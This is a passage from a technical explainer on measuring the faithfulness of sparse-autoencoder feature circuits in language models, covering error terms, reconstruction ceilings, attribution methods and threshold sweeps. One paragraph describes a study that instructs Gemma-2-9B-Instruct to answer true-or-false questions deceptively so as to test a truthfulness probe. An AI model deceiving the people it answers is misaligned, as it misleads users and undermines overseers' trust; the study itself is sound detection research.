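| Ablated | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.50 |
| Dropped everywhere | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.625 |
| Eligible as nodes, some selected | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.70 |

Errors held at their clean values are present in every run, including the one with all features ablated. If they contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the model still tends to favour the right verb without any features, which raises the baseline from 0.2 to 1.4. The score of 0.61 means that the selected features recover 61% of the remaining gap. The researcher can claim that much, but not that these features would produce the behaviour without the errors.

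The baseline should match how the circuit treats the errors. If the researcher kept the clean errors in the circuit but used 0.2 as the baseline, the circuit would score 2.3 / 3.0 = 0.77. An empty circuit would score 1.2 / 3.0 = 0.40, even though it contains no features.

Ablating the errors is the most direct test of a feature-based explanation. The researcher replaces each error term with its mean or its counterfactual value and still compares the result with the original model. A score of 0.50 supports the claim that the selected features recover half of the original model's behaviour without relying on anything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

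If the errors are dropped everywhere, the model runs on reconstructions alone in all three conditions, and the reference becomes its logit difference with every feature intact, which is 2.6 instead of 3.2. The resulting score describes the model with the SAEs inserted. This is a reasonable way to compare methods for selecting features, since they all have to use the same dictionary. But the score can be high even when the SAEs badly damage the model. If the reconstructed model's logit difference were only 0.5, a circuit that reached 0.47 would score 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90 while recovering 9% of the original gap.

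The last treatment selects error terms for the circuit in the same way as features. Marks and colleagues estimate the indirect effect of each error term and include the term if the estimate exceeds the node threshold. They argue that this is a principled way to separate the contributions of interpretable features from those of components that the SAEs haven't yet captured. Including error terms also keeps poor reconstruction from limiting the score, because a circuit with every feature and error term is the original model.

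A circuit that includes error nodes may contain parts nobody can interpret. An error node is also much larger than a feature node, because a feature contributes one number along a fixed direction, whereas an error term in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers that can point in any direction. With 19 SAEs, a six-token prompt has only 114 error nodes, compared with roughly 11,000 active features, so including all the error nodes would hardly change the circuit's node count. For this reason, Marks and colleagues say that circuits with error nodes can't be compared fairly with circuits made of neurons. A researcher who reports "70 nodes, faithfulness 0.70" should therefore say how many of the 70 are error nodes and how far the score falls without them.

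### The ceiling set by reconstruction

The reconstructed model's logit difference of 2.6 also puts the score with ablated errors in context. (Assume for simplicity that ablating the errors and dropping them have the same effect here.) With every feature intact and no error terms, faithfulness is

(2.6 − 0.2) / (3.2 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80

As a researcher adds more features to the circuit, the circuit's score approaches 0.80 instead of 1. Choosing better features cannot raise the score above 0.80 unless the chosen set outperforms the full dictionary.

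A circuit that scores 0.50 has a logit difference of 0.2 + 0.50 × 3.0 = 1.7. Measured against what the whole dictionary can achieve, it recovers

(1.7 − 0.2) / (2.6 − 0.2) = 1.5 / 2.4 = 0.625

Dividing 0.50 by 0.80 gives the same result. Half of the original gap is missing. The SAEs' reconstruction error accounts for 0.20 of the gap, and the features left out of the selection account for another 0.30. A better dictionary might recover the 0.20, but recovering the 0.30 requires adding features or choosing different ones.

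Reporting both figures helps because 0.50 measures how much of the original model's behaviour the circuit explains, while 0.625 measures how well the researcher chose from the available features. Reporting only 0.625 makes the explanation look better than it is, and reporting only 0.50 can make a good selection method look bad because the SAE is poor.

A circuit can score above the ceiling by leaving out features that oppose the correct verb. For example, if the omitted features together contribute −0.5, the circuit reaches 3.1 and scores 0.97. Researchers who see a score above the ceiling should look for omitted opposing features, because the reconstruction is no better than before.

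### Removing error terms from real circuits

Marks and colleagues measured how much their circuits for subject-verb agreement depended on error terms. They calculated faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, first with error terms eligible as nodes, then with all error terms removed, and finally with only the attention and MLP error terms removed. Removing an error term excludes it from the circuit, so it takes its mean value, like every other node outside the circuit.

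In both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited the score a circuit could reach, even with more features. Removing the attention and MLP errors was less disruptive.

The position of the SAEs is a likely explanation. If an SAE on an attention or MLP output misses part of what the block adds, the residual stream still contains everything that earlier layers wrote to it. A residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct the whole running sum, including information from many layers back. Whatever it fails to capture at one position is lost to the later layers there, unless attention can retrieve it from another position.

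Residual-stream losses can also accumulate. Suppose, as a simplification, that each residual-stream SAE preserves 95% of the signal for grammatical number and that later layers do nothing to restore it. Then 74% of the signal is left after the six layers of Pythia-70M, and only 26% after the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. A chain of SAEs can therefore have a low ceiling even when each SAE looks accurate on its own, so researchers need to measure the ceiling with all the SAEs in place.

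The published curves may understate the damage from ablating errors, because Marks and colleagues evaluate only the last two thirds of each circuit, which excludes errors in the earliest layers.

### Is the error just noise?

Early evidence suggested that the error is not random noise, which makes leaving it out harder to justify. In 2024, a test on GPT-2 small compared the SAE's reconstruction of a residual-stream activation with a randomly chosen vector at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Researchers called the errors "pathological" because they seemed to harm the model's predictions far more than their size could explain.

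Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the random vectors were a poor comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, but a random displacement spreads equally over all of them, so much of it falls in directions that matter little to the model. For a fairer comparison, they generated two artificial activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones and moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between the two. They also tried the difference between two real activations. Neither pair included the activation they were altering, because subtracting an activation from itself weakens its features and has an unusually large effect.

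On about 2 million tokens of web text, these displacements changed the output roughly as much as SAE errors of the same length. The match varied considerably between layers, so "no longer pathological" describes the average better than it describes each SAE. The match also doesn't mean the errors are harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a combination of features. Lee and Heimersheim's result fits the idea that an SAE error changes the same kind of content as an ordinary difference between two pieces of text.

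Lee and Heimersheim also studied "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation itself. These SAEs had large errors but changed the output little. When they lengthened the errors in the same direction, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two activations in that layer are typically about 82 apart. The length of an error is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling on faithfulness, and the combined effect of several errors may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

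Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the error from the activation. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case, so the error is not purely noise unrelated to the activation. The squared length of the error was even more predictable, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

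Some of this could come from reconstructions that are consistently too short, since the error would then point in the same direction as the activation. Reconstructions from Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, are about 10% shorter than the originals. But the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, where 1 would mean an identical direction, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. Shrinkage also affects two of the treatments differently, since mean ablation restores the average shortfall and dropping the error does not.

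Engels and colleagues then separated the predictable "linear" part of the error from the "nonlinear" remainder. They trained a new SAE on each part for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These modest differences are consistent with the linear part containing more features that a larger dictionary could still learn.

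Results from larger dictionaries support the same view. In the middle layers examined, at a fixed L0, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. Larger SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If the pattern continues, bigger dictionaries will raise the faithfulness ceiling but may not bring it to 1. However, that prediction is based on the variance of activations, and the persistent error might not affect the choice between "is" and "are".

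For text in general, both parts of the error harmed the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part alone back to the reconstruction in the same layer, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### What the errors contribute to agreement

In 2025, researchers examined what the error terms do for subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". Of about 50,500 prompts, they kept the 16,433 on which the intact model's logit difference exceeded 4, because small denominators had produced extreme scores on the others.

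They set the residual-stream errors at the last token to their means in every layer except the final two. Although every feature remained free to operate, faithfulness fell to 0.13. The researchers then kept the errors ablated and restored selected features to the strengths they had in the intact model:

| Features restored | Approximate faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The top feature in layer 18, active on plural subjects | No noticeable change |
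| The top 25 features in layer 18 | 0.6 |
| The top 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| The top 3 features in each of layers 16 to 21 | 1.0 |

The later features evidently depended on information that reached them through earlier error terms. The model may build up a feature over several layers, with the SAEs detecting it only when it is nearly complete. The earlier SAEs may also have failed to learn some relevant features.

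The experiment can't distinguish between these, and it doesn't prove that the errors affect the verb only through the restored features. Restoring a late feature supplies the intact model's information directly, so it can restore the right answer even if the errors normally also contribute by other routes. The findings are also preliminary and concern one grammatical construction in one model. But they show how a test with ablated errors can underrate a circuit. A set of late features may be sufficient to determine the verb and still score badly because the ablation has cut off its inputs.

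Engels and colleagues found related evidence that one layer's error can be expressed partly in terms of features elsewhere. They could predict up to about 10% of the total error in a residual-stream layer from the SAE outputs of preceding components.

### Attribution graphs and replacement models

Another approach replaces the MLPs themselves instead of inserting SAEs on their outputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a transcoder, a network that receives an MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few learned features. Because a transcoder imitates the MLP's computation rather than describing its output, as an SAE does, connections between features are easier to trace. If an earlier feature has strength f and writes in direction v, and a later feature responds to direction w, the direct contribution of the first to the second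 is f × (v · w), where only f depends on the prompt.

Transcoders have reconstruction errors too. Dunefsky and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by replacing one MLP with a transcoder and recording how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did about as well as, or better than, SAEs with a similar number of active features.

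*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extended the idea with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with these features gives a "replacement model", which corresponds to dropping the errors everywhere. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model, with 10 million features, chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were moderately difficult, since they included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

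To explain a model's answer to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model for that prompt. They add the errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. This match follows from the construction, as it does with an unaltered SAE, so it isn't evidence that the features work the same way as the original MLPs.

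They draw an attribution graph from this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. Each arrow represents one node's direct contribution to another. Error nodes send arrows to later nodes but receive none, because the graph does not explain where the errors come from.

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by the share of influence that comes from errors. They take the absolute value of every contribution and divide by the total entering each node, so that the incoming shares add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

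B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A small example shows how the scores work. Suppose the output "is" receives 4 from a singular-subject feature and 1 from an error. The feature itself receives 3 from the token "teacher" and 1 from an earlier error. The output therefore gets 80% of its input from the feature, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the token.

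The *replacement score* is the share of the output's influence that we can trace all the way back to the prompt, here 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The remaining 0.40 starts at one of the errors. The *completeness score* gives partial credit. It takes the non-error share of each node's input and averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The output has weight 1 and the feature 0.80, so the score is

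(1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.80) = 0.78

In this usage, higher completeness is better, unlike the completeness of Marks and colleagues, which should be close to 0.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph from separate transcoders for each layer had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer chains of features, and each additional step can add error.

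Ameisen and colleagues can remove less influential nodes from a graph and count them as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. This resembles the trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness, but completeness is calculated by adding up contributions within the graph, without ablating anything in the original model.

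A replacement score of 0.61 does not mean that the features would recover 61% of a logit difference, partly because influence scores add the absolute values of contributions, whereas the faithfulness ratio lets opposing contributions cancel. Suppose the logit difference receives +3 from one feature, −2 from another and +1 from an error, for a total of 2. The features account for 5/6 of the absolute influence, or 83%. But setting the error to zero reduces the total from 2 to 1, so the features preserve only half of the behaviour.

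Freezing creates another difference, because ablating nodes in the original model can shift attention patterns and change later errors, while the graph holds both constant. The graph also describes a single prompt and has no baseline like m(∅).

Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs with interventions in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. They kept attention frozen here too. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

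## Choosing which features to keep

A circuit may include only a hundred of the thousands of SAE features that are active on a prompt. Researchers usually rank features by an attribution score, which estimates each feature's indirect effect on the logit difference, and keep the highest-scoring ones. The estimates differ in accuracy and in how much compute they take, so the same model, prompts and SAEs can give different circuits and faithfulness curves. Some newer methods choose the whole set at once, and others rank features from recorded activations without intervening in the model.

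### Patching every feature in turn

Let m(a) be the logit difference when a researcher sets one feature to strength a and lets the later layers respond. If the feature has strength a₀ on the original prompt and a₁ on the counterfactual prompt, its exact indirect effect is

IE = m(a₁) − m(a₀)

One forward pass on each prompt gives m(a₀) and the strengths of all features, but finding m(a₁) takes another pass for every feature. The researcher can skip features that have the same strength on both prompts, since patching them changes nothing. If 10,000 features differ, ranking them on 300 prompt pairs still takes three million passes. That is manageable for a model as small as Pythia-70M, but larger models run more slowly and have more features.

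### Estimating the effect from a slope

Attribution patching replaces the extra passes with a derivative. For a small change in strength, a smooth function is close to a straight line, so

m(a₁) ≈ m(a₀) + m′(a₀) × (a₁ − a₀)

where m′(a₀) is the slope at the original strength. Subtracting m(a₀) from both sides gives

IE ≈ m′(a₀) × (a₁ − a₀)

One backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, gives the slope for every feature at once. The ranking therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many features there are.

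The slope for a feature is g · v, where g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation and v is the feature's direction. In the toy model of "The teacher", the later layers double the second number and subtract the first, so g = (−1, 2). The singular-noun feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and slope 1. Its strength falls from 2 to 0, so its estimated effect is −2. The plural-noun feature has direction (0.8, −0.6) and slope −2. Its strength rises from 0 to 1, so its estimated effect is also −2. Both estimates equal the exact effects because the toy model's later layers are linear. For an error term, the estimate is g · (ε₁ − ε₀), which is one score for the whole vector.

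If the code computes the error as x − x̂, every feature's slope comes out as zero, because changing a feature's strength alters the reconstruction and the error by opposite amounts. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant when they differentiate with respect to features. When they continue the backward pass to earlier layers, the gradient bypasses the SAE.

Attribution patching accurately estimated the effects of most features and error terms. It underestimated the effects of nodes in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream, whose influence passes through the most nonlinear layers before reaching the output.

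### Averaging the slope along the way

Attribution patching can fail when a feature's effect saturates. If the later layers compute a logit difference of 2 × min(a, 1), where a is the feature's strength, the logit difference rises to 2 as a reaches 1 and then stays flat. Suppose the feature has strength 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching in the counterfactual value lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0, an effect of −2. But the slope at strength 3 is zero, so attribution patching scores the feature 0 and the researcher discards it.

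Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slope over the whole interval between the two strengths. The method follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the change in a function equals its average slope times the distance travelled. In practice, a researcher takes the slope at N evenly spaced points:

IE ≈ (a₁ − a₀) × (1/N) × Σ m′(αa₀ + (1 − α)a₁), for α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N

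Marks and colleagues use N = 10, which in the saturating example puts the points at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The slope is 2 at the four points below 1 and zero at the other six, so the average slope is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.8 × (−3) = −2.4. With 100 points, the estimate is −2.04. The ten-point estimate is 20% larger in magnitude than the true effect of −2, but the feature is now ranked correctly.

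This method takes more passes. A researcher can move all the features of one SAE at once, but has to handle an SAE separately from those whose activations depend on it. Treating the 19 SAEs of Pythia-70M one by one, with ten steps each, would take 190 backward passes per prompt pair.

Moving features together also changes what the score means. For example, suppose the later layers compute an OR gate, 2 × min(a + b, 1), and both features have strength 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching either feature alone has no effect. If both move to zero together, the average slope for each is 1, so each scores −1. The scores add up to −2, which is the effect of patching both. They are wrong as estimates of the individual effects, but they stop the researcher from discarding both features when either one is enough to produce the output.

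### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the cost of attribution patching but alters the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the slope with a coefficient ρ, derived from an older method for tracing a network's output back to the inputs that contributed to it:

IE ≈ ρ × (a₁ − a₀)

To compute ρ, they hold the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the original prompt. The attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream become constants. An MLP's activation function multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x. They freeze this factor too, at the function's output divided by x.

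Some blocks also multiply two quantities that both depend on the same feature, so ordinary derivatives count the feature twice. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, which multiplies a query by a key. An input of 3 produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180. The slope of the product at 3 is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, so the first-order estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change. RelP halves the gradient at such multiplications, for instance in MLPs with a multiplicative gate.

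Applying these estimates to three cases of the saturating function shows where each goes wrong:

| Original and counterfactual strength | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, N = 10 | Output divided by input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | −2 | 0 | −2.4 | −2 |
| 0 to 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 3 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The frozen ratio is the slope of a straight line through zero, so it gives the exact answer when patching switches the feature off. When both prompts put the feature on the flat part of the curve, the ratio suggests an effect that doesn't exist. For a feature that starts at zero, it offers no improvement over the ordinary slope. (At zero itself the ratio is undefined, and the table uses its limit.)

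In real models, RelP has been much more accurate than attribution patching for some components. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in each of eight models. For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, rather than SAE features, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the SAE circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients and took far less computation. Arora and colleagues also found that using RelP made more difference for neurons than for SAE features.

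Freezing the attention weights can also cause RelP to miss features that matter. Subject-verb agreement across a relative clause depends on features that mark where the clause ends, and such a feature might work by directing attention back to the subject. If that is its only effect on the output, its RelP score is zero. Edin and colleagues similarly object that ignoring the attention weights in the backward pass can discard crucial information.

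### Predicting which later features switch on

The scores described so far estimate a feature's effect on the output. To draw connections between features, a researcher also needs to know each feature's effect on the features of later SAEs. This effect is hard to predict in TopK SAEs, a common design that computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest positive values as strengths, and sets the rest to zero.

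In an SAE that keeps the two highest-scoring features, three features might have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention in the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8, the second feature drops out and its strength falls from 3 to 0. The third feature takes its place. A first-order prediction that keeps the original selection would give the second feature a strength of 2.8 and the third a strength of 0.

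In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) set one feature at a time to zero in five public pairs of TopK SAEs on consecutive layers of small Pythia models. This changed which features the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature strengths.

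Li's correction, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every score, including those of unselected features, then reapplies the TopK rule. In one Pythia-70M pair, this lowered the median error in the predicted strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is exact and predicting no change scores 1. The problem is much smaller for SAEs that keep every positive score, like those Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, because a feature then enters at a strength near zero. In the one pair of this type that Li tested, the uncorrected error was 0.075.

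The margin graph predicted feature strengths more accurately than the uncorrected prediction did, but it was worse at predicting the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted strengths into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in the logit difference for subject-verb agreement with the change the intervention actually caused. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the uncorrected prediction, and 0.237 for predicting no change.

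The error term explains the reversal. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the underlying activation, and an opposite change in the error term cancels the excess. Li's test held the error at its value from before the intervention, so the full change in the reconstruction reached the later layers. A prediction that also updated the error might have done better. Li leaves open whether more accurate strengths would lead to more faithful circuits.

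The correction also offers no speed advantage at this scale. For 48 interventions at one position, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds on an A100, while rerunning the layer and reading off the exact strengths took 2.93 milliseconds. Marks and colleagues avoid the problem when they rank single nodes, because their gradient bypasses the later SAEs.

### Signs, examples and token positions

Researchers must combine the scores from hundreds of prompts into one ranking. Marks and colleagues average each feature's signed scores over the prompts and keep the feature if the absolute value of the average exceeds the node threshold. Their circuits therefore include features that push the model towards the wrong verb. Ranking by signed score would leave those features out, so it is better suited to finding what supports the right answer than to reproducing the model's behaviour.

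Averaging a feature's effect across prompts works only if the logit difference is defined consistently relative to the correct answer. In the toy model, patching the singular-noun feature changes "is" minus "are" by −2 on "The teacher" and by +2 on "The teachers", where the patch turns the feature on. The average is zero, so the most important feature drops out of the ranking. Measuring the correct verb minus the wrong one gives −2 on both prompts.

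Even with a consistent orientation, if a feature helps on some prompts and hurts on others, its scores can cancel when averaged. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this. *Decodability is Not Causality* averages the absolute gradient but leaves out the change in the feature's strength. Its ranking therefore measures how sensitive the output would be to a change in the feature, so a feature that is almost never active can still rank high.

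Averaging over prompts also understates the importance of rare features. A feature that changes the logit difference by −2 on one prompt in forty, and has no effect on the rest, has an average effect of −0.05. This is smaller in magnitude than the threshold of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used for their 86-node circuit. Many features for particular nouns will miss the threshold for this reason, although each may be essential on prompts containing its noun.

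In free text, Marks and colleagues count a feature once for all token positions, adding up its scores over the positions before averaging over prompts. A feature that scores −0.02 at each of ten positions then totals −0.2 and passes a threshold of 0.1 in absolute value, whereas on templated prompts each position is a separate node and all ten would fail. Conversely, a feature that scores −0.3 at one position and +0.3 at another totals zero and fails in free text, though both nodes would pass on templated prompts. The same threshold therefore selects different kinds of features in the two settings.

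Free text often lacks a counterfactual prompt as well. In that case, Marks et al. and Arora et al. use zero as the alternative strength, so the change in strength becomes −a₀. A feature that is inactive on a prompt therefore scores zero there, even if its inactivity helps produce the answer, as with the plural-noun feature on "The teacher". Features that are active on every prompt can now receive a nonzero score.

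### Training a mask over all features

Redundant features can each have an exact indirect effect of zero when patched one at a time. Edin and colleagues found a common source of such redundancy inside attention. If two positions carry the same information and each receives half the attention, ablating the score for one shifts its share to the other, and the output stays the same. Both the exact effect and the slope are then close to zero. For circuits of attention heads and MLPs, they approximate ablating several scores together by spreading the attention more evenly during the backward pass.

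*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (2025), an interim research report, dispenses with individual scores. Every feature gets a trainable mask value z between 0 and 1, and the model runs with the strength

z × f + (1 − z) × f̄

where f is the feature's normal strength and f̄ its mean at that token position. In outline, training minimises

mismatch between m(C) and m(M) + λ × (sum of all z)

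Training pushes each z towards 0 or 1, and the features left at 1 form the circuit. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Because the features stay in the model together during training, the value of keeping one depends on which others remain.

The set-up also places SAEs differently from that of Marks and colleagues. Three SAEs per layer would mean 240 for an 80-layer model, so the Gemma study uses only four, on the residual stream about ten layers apart. It also leaves out error nodes. According to the report, error nodes make bad SAEs look better, because a worse reconstruction moves more information into a single node, so a smaller circuit can get the same score.

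The researchers compared masks with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, indirect object identification (IOI), and two tasks about predicting the output of Python code. Masks gave higher faithfulness for the same number of features on every task. The difference was modest for agreement but large for looking up a name in a Python dictionary, where integrated gradients never recovered much more than half of the behaviour. The report's main result is a circuit with 95% faithfulness and fewer than 20 features.

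That number is hard to compare with the 86 nodes that recovered 21% in Pythia-70M. A circuit has far fewer places for nodes with four SAEs than with 19, and all the attention and MLP blocks between the four SAEs keep running, so the circuit shows what information has to pass through them but not how the model computes it. The study also calculates faithfulness as m(C) / m(M), without a baseline. On IOI, this four-SAE design makes it hard to keep circuits small, because they need a feature for every name at each SAE.

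A mask can also hide redundancy. If either of two features is enough to produce the behaviour, keeping both adds to the penalty without improving the match, so training tends to drop one. Optimising the score directly can also select features that are able to produce the behaviour but that the model doesn't normally use.

The researchers tested for this with a 55-feature agreement circuit. They ablated five random subsets of 14 features, and in most cases the logit difference fell by about as much in the circuit as in the full model. Ablating all 55 features in the full model brought it to zero. On some tasks, though, ablating the features chosen by integrated gradients left slightly less of the behaviour intact. When ten masks were trained with different penalties, the smaller circuits were almost entirely contained in the larger ones. This is reassuring about the choice of penalty, but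 it doesn't rule out other circuits that would do as well.

A better reason to trust the dictionary circuit is that it helped researchers predict a mistake by the model. The task is to output a person's age if their name is a key in the dictionary and the start of an error message if it is not. The circuit depended heavily on features that detect repeated words, so the researchers wrote a dictionary in which the name appeared as a value instead of a key. Looking up the name should produce an error, but Gemma 9B gave 66% probability to the first digit of an age and only 8% to the error message.

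### Choosing features from activations alone

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid both gradients and interventions. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on many texts, stores the feature strengths, and uses regression to predict each later feature from the earlier ones. If Z₁ and Z₂ hold the strengths at an earlier and a later location, it finds the matrix A that minimises

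‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The penalty on the absolute size of the entries sets most of them to zero, and the nonzero entries become the circuit's connections. A similar regression on the model's prediction selects the features that matter for the output.

CircuitLasso needs one forward pass per text and no backward pass. The compute needed for the regression doesn't depend on the length of the texts, but grows with the square of the dictionary size. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features have 268 million possible connections between them. The compute also grows with the square of the number of locations being connected, so the method has the clearest advantage for long texts and few locations.

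Yin and colleagues tested their regression method on 16 synthetic problems with known circuits and on IOI. It recovered the connections about as accurately as two gradient-based methods and was much faster. These tests used model components such as neurons, while the evidence for using the method on SAE features comes from a qualitative case study and a classification task. Yin and colleagues describe the regression as a stand-in for the model's real computation. They acknowledge that masks, unlike their method, optimise faithfulness directly, and they leave a comparison to future work.

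If two features always have the same strength and the later layers use only one of them, no method that relies only on recorded activations can determine which. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this. Ordinary prompts vary the activations only in certain directions, and if an intervention moves the activations in a new direction, no statistic calculated from those prompts can determine even the sign of the intervention's effect.

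One study compared gradient scores with linear probes, which are regressions that predict the model's output from an activation. It used SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When single features were set to zero, the gradient gave the right sign for 91% to 97% of the nonzero effects and the probe for 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted zero for features active only at earlier positions, which counted as wrong.

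Guo and colleagues then chose up to ten features per task by each method and ablated them on new prompts. For every model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. They had a larger average effect than sets chosen by a more elaborate statistical method in only three of the four models. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned single-feature tests. When they added a feature's direction at five times its maximum observed strength, the actual effect usually differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half the estimate's size.

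*Decodability is Not Causality* found a similar gap for a probe that detects truthfulness. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the features of one SAE by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking included 12 of the same features, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many features were ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only on the probe list changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%.

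A probe can still help find relevant features if the ranking takes their strengths into account. The researchers trained a mask to reproduce the probe's output from the features' actual contributions, without using the model's answers. Ablating the mask's top 16 features changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features whose directions best matched the probe. The gap between shared and probe-only features shrank when the researchers ranked them on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Ablating the shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features.

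## Varying the threshold and drawing the curve

A faithfulness score describes one circuit, and that circuit's size depends on the node threshold. A lower threshold includes more features and usually gives a higher score. Researchers therefore test a series of circuits, from very small ones up to the whole model, and plot faithfulness against size. How they sample, average and summarise the curve can decide which of two methods or models looks better.

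### The sweep

1. Split the prompt pairs into one set for choosing nodes and another for testing circuits. Settings that need tuning, such as the final circuit size, call for a third set.
2. Score every node on the first set with attribution patching, integrated gradients or another ranking method.
3. Set a node threshold, and put every node whose score exceeds it in absolute value into the circuit.
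4. Run the model on the test prompts with the complement ablated.
5. Record the average logit difference and the number of nodes in the circuit.
6. Subtract the fully ablated model's logit difference, then divide by the gap between the intact and the fully ablated model.
7. Lower the threshold and repeat steps 3 to 6.

The intact and fully ablated models don't change with the threshold, so each needs to be measured only once. Sweeping 20 thresholds over 40 test prompts takes only 800 forward passes, however many nodes the model has. Ablating the circuit instead of its complement at each threshold gives a matching curve for completeness.

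Suppose a model has 10,000 nodes, and a sweep gives these results:

| Circuit size | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 1.10 |
| 5,000 | 3.35 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.00 |

A good ranking differs from a bad one only in the scores between the two ends of the curve. An empty circuit is the fully ablated model and a circuit with every node is the intact model, so the curve for any ranking, even a random one, starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the researcher ablates the error terms at every circuit size, the curve ends at the ceiling set by reconstruction instead of at 1.

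### Thresholds and top-k selection

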